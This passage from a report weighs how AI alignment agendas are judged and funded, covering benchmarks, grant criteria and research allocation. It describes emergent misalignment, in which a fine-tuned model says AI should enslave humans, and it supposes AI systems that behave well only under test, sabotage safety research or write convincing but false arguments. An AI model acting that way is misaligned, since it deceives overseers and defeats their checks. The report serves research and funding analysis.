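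Agent foundations lost support, though no single result refuted it. Large language models became the most capable AI systems without anyone first working out a theory of ideal agents, and funders lost interest in theories that didn't address how these models work. In 2024 MIRI announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. MIRI's judgement was about the time available, so it doesn't show that the mathematical questions were bad.

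### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues published a result they had found by accident. They had trained OpenAI's model GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user about them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The model didn't change in this way when the users in the training examples had asked for flawed code, for instance to teach a class about security.

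The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment. Before publishing it, they asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and those researchers rated the real one highly surprising. So a funder would have had no reason to expect it. The group had been studying something else, which is a point in favour of Fischer's advice to support experiments that can detect many things.

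Other researchers followed it up within months. OpenAI used sparse autoencoders to compare a model before and after the harmful training, and found features that seemed to represent a "misaligned persona", or a type of character the model was playing. Strengthening or weakening these features changed how badly the model behaved. Training the model on a few hundred good examples largely restored its behaviour. Nobody had specified the persona in advance, so this was a kind of success for autoencoders that Google DeepMind's test could not have shown.

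The work also led to a new training method called inoculation prompting, in which researchers tell a model during training that its bad behaviour is wanted. If a model misbehaves widely because it has learned that it is a bad character, this should limit the misbehaviour. Arb Research lists four works on the method from 2025, including two that report that it works.

Some of this work followed quickly because the effect takes few resources to study. A student with a few thousand examples and a small model can contribute within weeks. A question that required a new theory or a frontier model would attract fewer papers even if it mattered more. It is also unclear how much the effect matters for the ordinary training of large models, since companies don't usually train them on a narrow set of harmful examples.

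### What the counts of papers and events show

A genealogy of AI safety research posted on a forum in July 2026 covers many more agendas. Its author collected 323 events from 2005 to mid-2026, such as the founding of an organisation, a grant or an important paper. Each entry records one fact from a primary source, with its year, the people or organisation involved, the research direction, any money involved, and the author's confidence. The charts link a period, an organisation and a research direction when they occur in the same event. These links show who worked on what, but not whether one idea led to another, and the author says the genealogy's causal explanations are interpretation.

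Work on foundations and strategy fell from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60%. But the early period has only nine events and the late one has 82, so the number of foundations and strategy events went from about six to about five. This work did not clearly shrink; its share fell because the rest of the field grew. The author also searched recent years more thoroughly, so even the change in shares is only a rough guide.

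For each direction, the author also counted arXiv papers whose titles or abstracts contain certain phrases. Papers on human feedback and closely related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, making this by far the most fruitful of the four cases by this measure. But the author attributes the rise to the method becoming a standard way to train language models, after which people stopped thinking of it as a safety topic. The count doesn't separate safety research from work on making assistants more useful, which could account for most of the 1,777 papers.

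A separate count from 2026 used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Safety papers rose from nine in 2019, or 0.3% of that year's papers, to 999 in 2026, or 8.3%. The 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. Of the 2,328 safety papers across all years, 657 were on interpretability, 457 were on alignment training (which includes human feedback), and only 27 were on agent foundations.

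These figures depend heavily on what counts as safety. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* used a very broad definition and found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, around 2% of all AI research. The conference count was 215 for 2019 to 2023. Much of the gap is because that count covered only three conferences, but some must come from the difference in definitions. ETO also found that the average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article, but its definition is too broad for this difference to show much about any particular alignment agenda.

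A low count may also mean that an agenda is neglected rather than unfruitful. The conference count includes only nine papers on AI control, which aims to get useful work safely from AI systems that may be working against their users. It includes only five on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them. Both agendas are young, and researchers often publish such work as reports or forum posts, which the count leaves out. Agent foundations has the same problem, but lack of money is a less convincing explanation for its low count, because in the genealogy it had received more grant money than its number of papers would predict. Telling whether it was neglected or unfruitful would require knowing how many people had worked on it and for how long, which neither count records.

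Researchers may also not know about useful work in neighboring fields. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They define safety research as work on problems such as deceptive AI and loss of control, and ethics research as work on problems such as bias and accountability. They classified papers by keywords and found that 83% of collaborations were between authors in the same field, and that 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields.

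The division may be less sharp than this suggests, because among authors with at least two papers, just over half had used keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller's percentages for each camp add up to 83% only if every collaboration is between authors who were each assigned to one camp, so the study seems to have either left out these mixed authors or assigned them to a single camp. Still, if most follow-on work stays within one camp, it is weak evidence of the kind of value Alvin Weinberg looked for, which is how much a field helps neighbouring fields.

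### The safetywashing test

None of these counts shows whether AI systems have become safer. Researchers often measure safety with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. But a model can score better on a safety benchmark just by being more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for the practice of presenting gains in capability as progress on safety, and it proposes a test for identifying benchmarks that make this easy.

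They began with the scores of 26 chat models on capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used a statistical method called principal component analysis to combine these into one capability score per model, giving more weight to the benchmarks that best separated the models. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the benchmark scores. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The table gives some of the results, with the safety scores arranged so that higher means safer.

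| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −0.31 |
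| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured capability. They recommended that researchers report how strongly each new safety benchmark correlates with capability, and that they work on problems that greater capability alone won't solve.

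The MT-Bench result matters most for judging human feedback. Training a model on people's preferences should raise its score, but so should making it larger, so a higher score does not show that a company has made any progress on alignment beyond making a better product. This supports the critics' view that the success of human feedback is poor evidence of safety.

The test is less fair to research on supervising AI systems. Scientists use QuALITY and a similar benchmark, GPQA, to study whether a person can get correct answers with help from an AI system that knows more than they do. The important result is how much the help improves the person's judgement. A more capable model will answer more of the questions by itself, but that doesn't show that the supervision method is useless.

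A high correlation between safety and capability scores can also be a sign of success. A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, Ren and colleagues' summary of their paper, objected that newer models may be both more capable and safer because companies have applied more safety research to them. One of the authors agreed that the correlations depend on which models are in the sample, but called them a practical starting point for working out which problems will persist. Ren and colleagues also hope for training methods that make safety improve along with capability. If every company adopted such a method, safety scores would track capability, and the benchmark would look as if it measured only capability.

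Later studies found that a safety benchmark's correlation with general capability depends heavily on the choice of models and scoring rule. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four benchmarks for AI agents, including R-Judge, in which a model reads records of an agent's actions and decides whether the actions were unsafe. Across their first nine models, the share of harmless records that a model correctly called harmless had a correlation of 0.85 with its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Across 20 models, that correlation was only 0.16, while the correlation between R-Judge's official score and MMLU was 0.76. The official score is also easy to game, since a program that calls every record unsafe would beat five of the 21 models they tested.

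*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 benchmarks across 53 models. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models differently. One version of BBQ, a benchmark for bias, ranked models more like reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks, and companies often report it as their only measure of bias. Ren and colleagues had already found a correlation of 0.77 between capability and scores on a version of BBQ in which the text contains the answer. A benchmark that has a low correlation with capability can still be a bad measure of safety, because it may measure something unrelated to safety or mostly noise.

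Some safety measures are likely to get worse as models become more capable. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which people might judge less safe than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 could help design a weapon. The same advance can make a model better at following instructions and more dangerous when someone misuses it. No single score can show whether an agenda has made AI safer overall, because that depends on how much each effect matters.

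### Where Lakatos's test gives a verdict

Lakatos would have asked whether each agenda keeps making new predictions and whether some come true. Human feedback clearly meets this standard as a way to train AI. Its supporters correctly predicted that a method that worked on simulated robots would also work on language models, when many researchers thought it impractical.

Informed people disagree about human feedback as a route to aligning very capable AI. Christiano thinks researchers had to implement the basic method before they could study its failures, and that doing so has helped work on harder problems. *What just happened?* argues that the case for it mostly gave people at AI companies an excuse to build more powerful systems. Its success with chatbots can't settle this, because both sides expected the basic method to become inadequate at some point. The important prediction is that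 debate or a similar method will let people supervise an AI system that knows much more than they do. Nobody has yet shown this for the systems of most concern.

Research on emergent misalignment looks fruitful so far. No theory had predicted the original result, but the idea that the model had learned to play a bad character led to a new prediction about inoculation prompting, which experiments confirmed. However, the agenda is less than two years old, and Bohr's programme also looked excellent at that age before it stalled.

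Whether sparse autoencoders have proved fruitful depends on what their supporters predicted. Google DeepMind's test is strong evidence against them if supporters expected features to beat simpler methods at detecting known dangers. But if features were expected to reveal things nobody had thought to look for, OpenAI's discovery of the misaligned persona is evidence for them. Supporters could make future results easier to judge by stating in advance which tasks an autoencoder should do better than a simple classifier.

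This report doesn't judge whether agent foundations has been fruitful, because a theorem about an ideal agent doesn't predict what any particular AI model will do. *What just happened?* expresses continued excitement about the agenda as a way to align the neural networks that companies are building anyway. Supporters could test that version of the agenda by using their theory to predict something about a real model that engineers don't already expect.

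## How should alignment agendas be chosen when their value is uncertain?

Funders have to choose among alignment agendas long before anyone knows which will prove fruitful, and the sums are growing quickly. Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, expects to commit over $1 billion to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2026, up from $168 million in 2024 (*We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). Alignment research is only part of this. Coefficient Giving is also preparing for the possibility that AI transforms the world within a few years, which would leave it less time to learn from its mistakes than most funders of science have.

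### What funders ask of a proposal

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million for work in 21 research areas. It marked eight as favourites, including experiments on models that pretend to be aligned, and set a high bar for three others. Applicants began with a 300-word summary. Open Philanthropy warned that the list leaned towards areas its staff knew, and did not present it as a ranking of the most important research.

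The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) explained its five criteria for proposals in *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. To count as innovative, for example, a project had to go beyond small improvements to existing work, and to count as actionable, it needed clear outputs and a plan for getting people to use them. The institute added in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that a proposal had to meet all five criteria. It had no preference between theory and experiment, or between immediate and long-term benefits.

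Requiring a pass on every criterion can exclude a lot of good work if the judgements are unreliable. Suppose a good proposal has an 80% chance of passing each of five criteria, and the judgements are independent. It will then pass all five only 33% of the time. Real judgements overlap, so the true figure would probably be higher, but the rule still favours proposals with no obvious weakness over those with one great strength. UK AISI also had a tight timetable. It planned to take a week over the first-stage applications and received more than 800, each with up to 1,200 words on the problem, the plan and the budget.

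EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of donors, is much smaller and less formal. In 2026 it replaced its Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, with a Transformative AI Fund that began with about $1 million. The new fund mostly makes grants below $150,000 to people starting something new, and anyone can apply at any time. Its managers expect most grants to achieve little and a few to make up for the rest. This approach suits research whose value varies enormously, but a funder that expects most grants to achieve little will find it hard to tell bad luck from bad judgement unless it follows many grants for years.

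UK AISI's criteria cover the problem, the plan, the team and the practical use of the results, but not what further research an answer would make possible. For its separate Challenge Fund, UK AISI asks for research that would not happen without its money. Other funders could easily ask for the same. Few of the measures used to evaluate past research consider whether the work would have happened without the funding.

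EA Funds has made the clearest promise to publish what its grants achieve. It plans regular public reports, quarterly at first, with an assessment of impact. UK AISI requires a final report from each project and checks whether the project achieved the agreed outcomes, but it doesn't say in its guidance that it will publish these checks. Coefficient Giving's staff have followed their AI grants since 2015 and learn partly from private information that only funders receive, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post. This may have made them better judges of grants, but outsiders can't check whether it has. One commenter on the post asked Coefficient Giving to reflect publicly on its old grant to OpenAI, which the commenter thought looked terrible in hindsight.

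### Lists of problems and researchers' opinions

AI companies and funders influence which questions researchers choose by publishing lists of problems they would like others to solve. Anthropic asked members of its Alignment Science team to describe research directions they thought important, then grouped the answers into categories such as measuring alignment, monitoring AI systems and supervising systems smarter than people. It called the result a "tasting menu" and did not rank the problems or claim to have covered the field. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, consulted experts in universities, companies and nonprofits for its 2026 agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, and also welcomes proposals on questions it did not list.

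Such lists are useful because the people who write them know which results they could use. Alvin Weinberg wanted scientists in neighbouring fields to judge research for much the same reason. But Anthropic's list is in effect a small survey of one team, and people tend to think the problems closest to their own work are important.

A larger survey would reduce this bias, but researchers may disagree as much as those in *TASTE* did, and an average can hide that disagreement. An agenda that half of researchers rate 9 out of 10 and half rate 1 gets the same average as one that everyone rates 5. The divisive agenda may well be the better choice for a funder that can tolerate failures, although the study of machine-learning papers that reviewers disagreed about gives little reason to expect this. A survey would be more useful if it reported the spread of opinions and asked separately how likely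 an agenda is to succeed and how much success would matter.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Before choosing proposals, a funder has to decide which problems to work on. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* describes a common test with three parts. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how badly. Tractability is whether more money would lead to significant progress. Neglectedness is how little money and attention the problem already gets. For example, cancer kills about eight times as many people as tuberculosis but gets about 100 times as much research funding, or roughly 12 times as much per death. Other things being equal, an extra dollar should therefore do more good in tuberculosis research.

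A more formal version multiplies three quantities:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars)

These stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Suppose researchers spend $10 million a year on one agenda and $100 million on another. An extra $1 million is a 10% increase for the small agenda but a 1% increase for the large one. If the agendas are equally important and tractable, the extra money does ten times as much good in the small one.

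The formula is correct, but to know how much of a problem a 10% increase in resources would solve, someone must already know roughly what the extra money would achieve. They could then calculate the benefit directly, without considering neglectedness. In practice, people use the test when they don't know this, and treat neglectedness as a rough sign that easy work remains.

That sign can mislead. An agenda may be small because capable people tried it and gave up. It may also need a minimum number of researchers, so that three would achieve nothing but 30 would achieve a lot. And almost any agenda looks neglected if defined narrowly enough. AI control had only nine papers in the count from three machine-learning conferences, but a narrow topic within interpretability might have had even fewer.

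How neglected an agenda is can also change faster than the figures are updated. In 2026 Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which helped pioneer AI control. Someone who chose control because of those nine papers might find it already well funded. If several funders notice the same gap and don't tell one another, they may all fund work to fill it.

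Coefficient Giving now gives less weight to tractability and more to importance, because problems that look hopeless can become manageable within a few years. Recent AI solutions to old mathematical problems support this view. Giving importance more weight is reasonable when comparing lead poisoning with a rarer disease, since people can count the deaths. This approach is harder to apply within alignment, where an agenda's importance depends on how future AI systems will fail.

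The forum post *Evaluation Frameworks* also objects that people apply the test too widely. It was designed to compare broad causes, but people usually choose between particular projects, and a good project in a crowded area can easily be better than a poor one in a neglected area. The test also leaves out fruitfulness, except when an estimate of importance happens to include what an answer would lead to.

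### Why a field might divide its effort

Even if everyone agreed on which agenda was best, it might be a mistake for everyone to work on it. The philosopher Philip Kitcher illustrated this in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) with the eighteenth-century dispute over phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly released. He imagines that the phlogiston theory was slightly ahead until noon on April 23, 1787, when an experiment by Antoine Lavoisier put the rival theory ahead by 0.51 to 0.49 (an example discussed in *Research motivations and the division of cognitive labor*). If every chemist worked on the better-supported theory, the whole field would switch within days. Each chemist would be acting sensibly, but the field would do better to keep some people on each theory.

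Kitcher's solution was that scientists also want credit, and can get more of it where they have fewer competitors. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens developed a related argument about the custom of rewarding only the first person to make a discovery. Someone who joins a crowded programme is less likely to be first, so some scientists have a reason to work on a less promising one. Strevens argued that the custom divides scientists between programmes especially efficiently.

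These models assume that scientists know how each programme's chance of success rises with the number of people working on it, and where everyone else is working. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg found that the models behave quite differently if scientists know slightly less, according to Weisberg's project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*. Alignment researchers know much less than the models assume. They disagree about which agendas could work at all, and companies keep some of their research private.

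Kevin Zollman made a different case for diversity with computer simulations in which scientists test two methods and share their results with colleagues. When all the scientists saw each other's results, the group agreed sooner but was more likely to settle on the worse method, because a few misleading early results could lead them all to stop testing the better one. Zollman compared this to the effect of the misleading 1954 study of stomach bacteria. Sarita Rosenstock and colleagues later found that the effect is mostly limited to hard problems, where scientists are few and their evidence is weak. Alignment seems to fit that description, and many of its researchers read the same forums and papers.

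Diversity can still be the wrong goal. Weisberg and Muldoon modeled research approaches as points on a landscape, where height represents value and scientists learn the terrain only by exploring it. They argued that a field benefits from a mix of search strategies, including deliberately avoiding what others have tried. *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) found errors in this argument and showed that seeking out novel approaches need not be the best strategy. This is a reason to be cautious about criteria that reward innovation for its own sake. An agenda deserves support because it might work if the others don't, and a new agenda won't necessarily meet that condition.

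Moving people between agendas also takes time and money, as Viola (2015) emphasises in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*. An expert in interpretability can't become a learning theorist in a few months. A funder that may want a second agenda in three years has to train or recruit people for it now, even if it would prefer to put every current researcher on the first.

Funders have divided their money very differently. The AI Security Institute spread its first round across 60 projects. In one, economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems in check. In another, Stanford researchers are trying to make the results of AI training more predictable. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, approved $160 million for a single new alignment organisation, Resolution, led by Geoffrey Irving. A large organisation can do work that a £500,000 project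 can't, but a mistake about its direction also costs much more.

### Two grants and two agendas

Suppose a funder has two grants and wants at least one of two agendas to succeed. One grant gives agenda A a 30% chance of success, and a second raises this to 40%. One grant gives agenda B a 20% chance. Whether splitting the grants is better than giving both to A depends on how the two agendas are related.

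| How the funder uses its two grants | B's chance of helping if A fails | Chance of at least one success in time |
|---|---|---|
| Both on A | – | 40% |
| One each, and B can succeed only if A fails | 29% | 50% |
| One each, and the two are independent | 20% | 44% |
| One each, independent, but B's answer has an even chance of arriving too late | 10% | 37% |
| One each, and B can succeed only if A does | 0% | 30% |

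If the two agendas succeed or fail independently, both fail 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the time, which leaves a 44% chance that at least one succeeds. If B's answer comes too late half the time, B's chance of producing a useful answer falls to 10%, and both fail 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of the time.

A reviewer who scored B by itself would always give it a 20% chance of success under split funding. But splitting the grants can be the best choice or the worst, depending on B's chance of helping if A fails. Splitting is better than spending everything on A only if that chance is above one in seven (about 14%). Funders seldom ask reviewers to estimate it, although it determines how useful a second agenda is as insurance.

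Two agendas can easily share a weakness. For example, two agendas that rely on AI systems writing out their reasoning in plain language may both fail if future systems stop doing so. Supporting both would provide little protection, even though it would look like diversification. A funder could check for shared weaknesses by asking applicants what would have to be true for their method to work, and looking for assumptions that appear in many proposals.

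Nobody can estimate these chances to within five percentage points, and an error that small could change which choice is better. If the second grant raised A's chance to 45% instead of 40%, giving both grants to A would be slightly better than the independent split. The example also assumes that one success is enough. The case for splitting would be stronger if success with B added something even after A had succeeded.

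A funder with time to spare could pay for A first and support B only if A fails. Because A succeeds 30% of the time, the funder would spend 1.7 grants on average instead of two, and the overall chance of success would still be 44%. But if waiting gives B's answer a 50% chance of arriving too late, the overall chance falls to 37%. Whether to wait therefore depends largely on how soon the funder expects dangerous systems.

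### Measurable questions and the hardest problems

People in the field disagree about how much to favour questions with quick, measurable feedback. *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects* (Orpheus16 and danesherbs, 2023) describes a junior researcher who chose what to work on by asking whether he would get feedback within the first week, or even the first day, and whether any plausible result would change his mind.

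The best argument for this approach is that researchers without feedback can be wrong for years and not notice. Google DeepMind's team changed its priorities because it could compare sparse autoencoders with a simple classifier. Nobody had a similar test for agent foundations. Measurement can also reveal problems that no theorist predicted, as it did with emergent misalignment. And if powerful AI is only a few years away, research that takes a decade to produce any result is unlikely to help.

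Critics reply that researchers can measure only the failures they can safely produce, and these may not be the ones that matter. A system that can tell when it is being tested could behave well in every test. A method that accounts for half of what a model is doing can look impressive in a paper, even if the dangerous part is in the other half. Better scores would then make people more confident even though the systems were no safer. Open Philanthropy accepts much of this. It expects many current techniques to fail in more capable systems because they rely on "the AI being unable to completely outsmart us", and it thinks the remaining problems probably need fundamental research.

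Yet in 2025 the funder set a high bar for three topics, including conceptual research on the risks of powerful AI and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems. This could be sensible, since good proposals on these topics are hard to write and hard to recognise. But a funder that is stricter with hard-to-measure questions will end up funding mostly measurable ones, even if it believes the others matter more.

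People who favour measurable questions can answer that a problem isn't tractable just because it's important. If experts can't tell good conceptual research from bad, more funding will produce more of both. They can add that experiments sometimes help researchers take on harder questions later, as Paul Christiano hoped work on human feedback would.

Researchers can make some hard questions partly measurable, such as how to train an AI system that is clever enough to exploit the mistakes of the people judging its answers. Anthropic suggests starting with a task where the right answers are known, deliberately adding errors to the judgements, and making sure the AI system understands those errors. Researchers would train the system on the flawed judgements, with and without a proposed remedy, and compare its answers with the right ones. This would give a clear result within weeks. The weakness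 is that the errors researchers choose may differ in kind from the mistakes people make when judging a superhuman system.

The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether the failures of future systems will resemble the failures people can create and study now. No experiment on current systems can fully settle this, so funding only one kind of research is risky. But a funder can ask each side for what it tends to leave out. Applicants with a measurable question should explain why a better score would still matter in a much more capable system. Applicants with a hard-to-measure question should name a result they expect within a year or two that people outside their agenda don't expect.

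### Which questions to leave for AI researchers

AI systems can already do some of the measurable work. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents at Anthropic had reduced ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is good evidence that people can delegate a question to AI systems once they have defined the failure and found a way to measure it. It is weaker evidence about the largest models, and it doesn't show that AI systems can decide which failures to measure. In *TASTE*, most models scored close to chance when choosing between safety proposals.

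The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why the two kinds of work differ. If people can tell whether an AI system has done a task well, they can train it on their judgements, or keep adjusting it until the results improve. Judging the work is easiest when the aim is to raise a number. It is harder but still feasible for empirical research, because scientists have long checked one another's experiments. It is hardest for conceptual research, where people can often check an argument only by thinking about it and seeing whether it convinces them. An AI system trained on such judgements could learn to write arguments that sound right but aren't. Even if the system were honest, readers might not know how to judge its work.

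People face the same difficulty when they judge human researchers, and Carlsmith admits that alignment researchers disagree about which existing work is good. But people usually have some evidence that a colleague is trying to get the right answer. They may have much less evidence that an AI system is, so they have to rely more on checking its work.

Carlsmith hopes that delegating empirical research will make it possible to delegate the rest. AI systems could run many experiments on ways to check AI work, such as testing whether a supervision method catches errors that people planted. If some of these methods prove reliable, people could use them to judge conceptual research too. This is plausible, but it depends on whether methods that catch errors in experiments also catch errors in arguments. It could also fail if the AI systems were deliberately sabotaging the research, a danger that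 Carlsmith treats separately.

The choice also depends on how soon AI agents could do the work. Suppose a team starting now would need three years to answer a question, but 18 months from now AI agents will be able to answer it in two months. The agents would finish 16 months before the team, so the team should work on something else unless someone needs a partial answer sooner. If the agents have only an even chance of being good enough by then, starting now may still be worthwhile as insurance.

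The best questions to leave for AI agents are therefore those that have a trusted measure and divide into many short, separate tasks, since thousands of agents can work on them at once. People should start now on work that AI agents can't easily speed up, such as a theory in which each step depends on the last. They should also start on the measures themselves, because the agents will produce very little of value if they improve the wrong measure. Keeping some tests hidden from the agents would help reveal methods that merely exploit the known test.

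### Keeping track of choices

The evidence doesn't show exactly how a funder should divide its money, but it does support some ways of learning from each decision. The easiest is to record forecasts before making a grant, preferably from several people, since averaged forecasts have done better than most individual ones. Reviewers could estimate separately how likely a method is to work and how valuable it would be if it did, as well as how likely it is to work if the funder's main agenda fails.

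Recording forecasts need not slow down grantmaking. A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator, and the funder recently took just 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to involve mathematicians in AI safety. Both people could write down a few probabilities in minutes. The forecasts should be about events that someone can check within five years, such as whether another research group has used the method, because there is little evidence that reviewers can predict further ahead.

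A cheap first test can be worth more than a better forecast. In the example of the two grants, suppose a small pilot study of B always succeeds if B would work, and succeeds half the time if B wouldn't. The pilot then has a 60% chance of succeeding, and if it does, B's chance of success rises from 20% to 33%. If the pilot fails, the funder gives both grants to A. The overall chance of success rises from 44% to 48%. A second grant to A adds 10 percentage points, so by that standard the pilot, which adds 4, is worth up to about 40% of a grant.

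Coefficient Giving's new programme for founders of AI safety organisations provides funding partly in stages. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, founders can get between $200,000 and $2 million to develop and test an idea over 9 to 18 months, and can apply for up to $20 million as soon as it goes well. The funder warns them that they will have little feedback, and that their goal of avoiding a catastrophe is "nearly impossible to measure". Founders who can show early results will find it easier to get more money, so staged funding could favour measurable questions even more. To avoid this, funders could accept a different first test for theoretical work, such as a proof of a simple case or a precise statement of the problem that critics agree with.

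Researchers and funders should also agree at the start on what would make them stop. UK AISI pays its grants monthly, after the work, and researchers must report on their milestones to get the money. This allows it to end a failing project, but it also gives researchers a reason to complete milestones that no longer matter. The group that discovered emergent misalignment was studying something else, and under a strict check against agreed outcomes, the discovery would have counted as a distraction. It would be better to agree on a result that would make the plan not worth continuing, and to let the researchers propose a new use for the remaining money. For example, a team could agree to stop developing a new way to detect deception if it still did worse than a simple classifier after a year. This would provide the time limit that Feyerabend found missing in Lakatos, although the parties would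 have to choose it themselves.

Little direct evidence shows that stopping conditions improve research. The successful investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute had unusual freedom to fail early and change direction, which suggests that meeting a stopping condition should end a plan without ending the researcher's career. Orpheus16 and danesherbs offer a similar heuristic, asking how easy it would be to leave a project that isn't working out.

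Finally, funders could look again at the proposals they rejected. UK AISI gives unsuccessful applicants individual feedback only if they reach the shortlist. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, so UK AISI may have time to find out what became of the rejected ideas before the next one.

Combining several funders' records may not be difficult. In its 2024 call *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation*, the AI Safety Fund asked applicants whether it could share their materials with other potential funders. Funders could also ask on their forms for permission to contact applicants again in two years, whether or not they receive funding.
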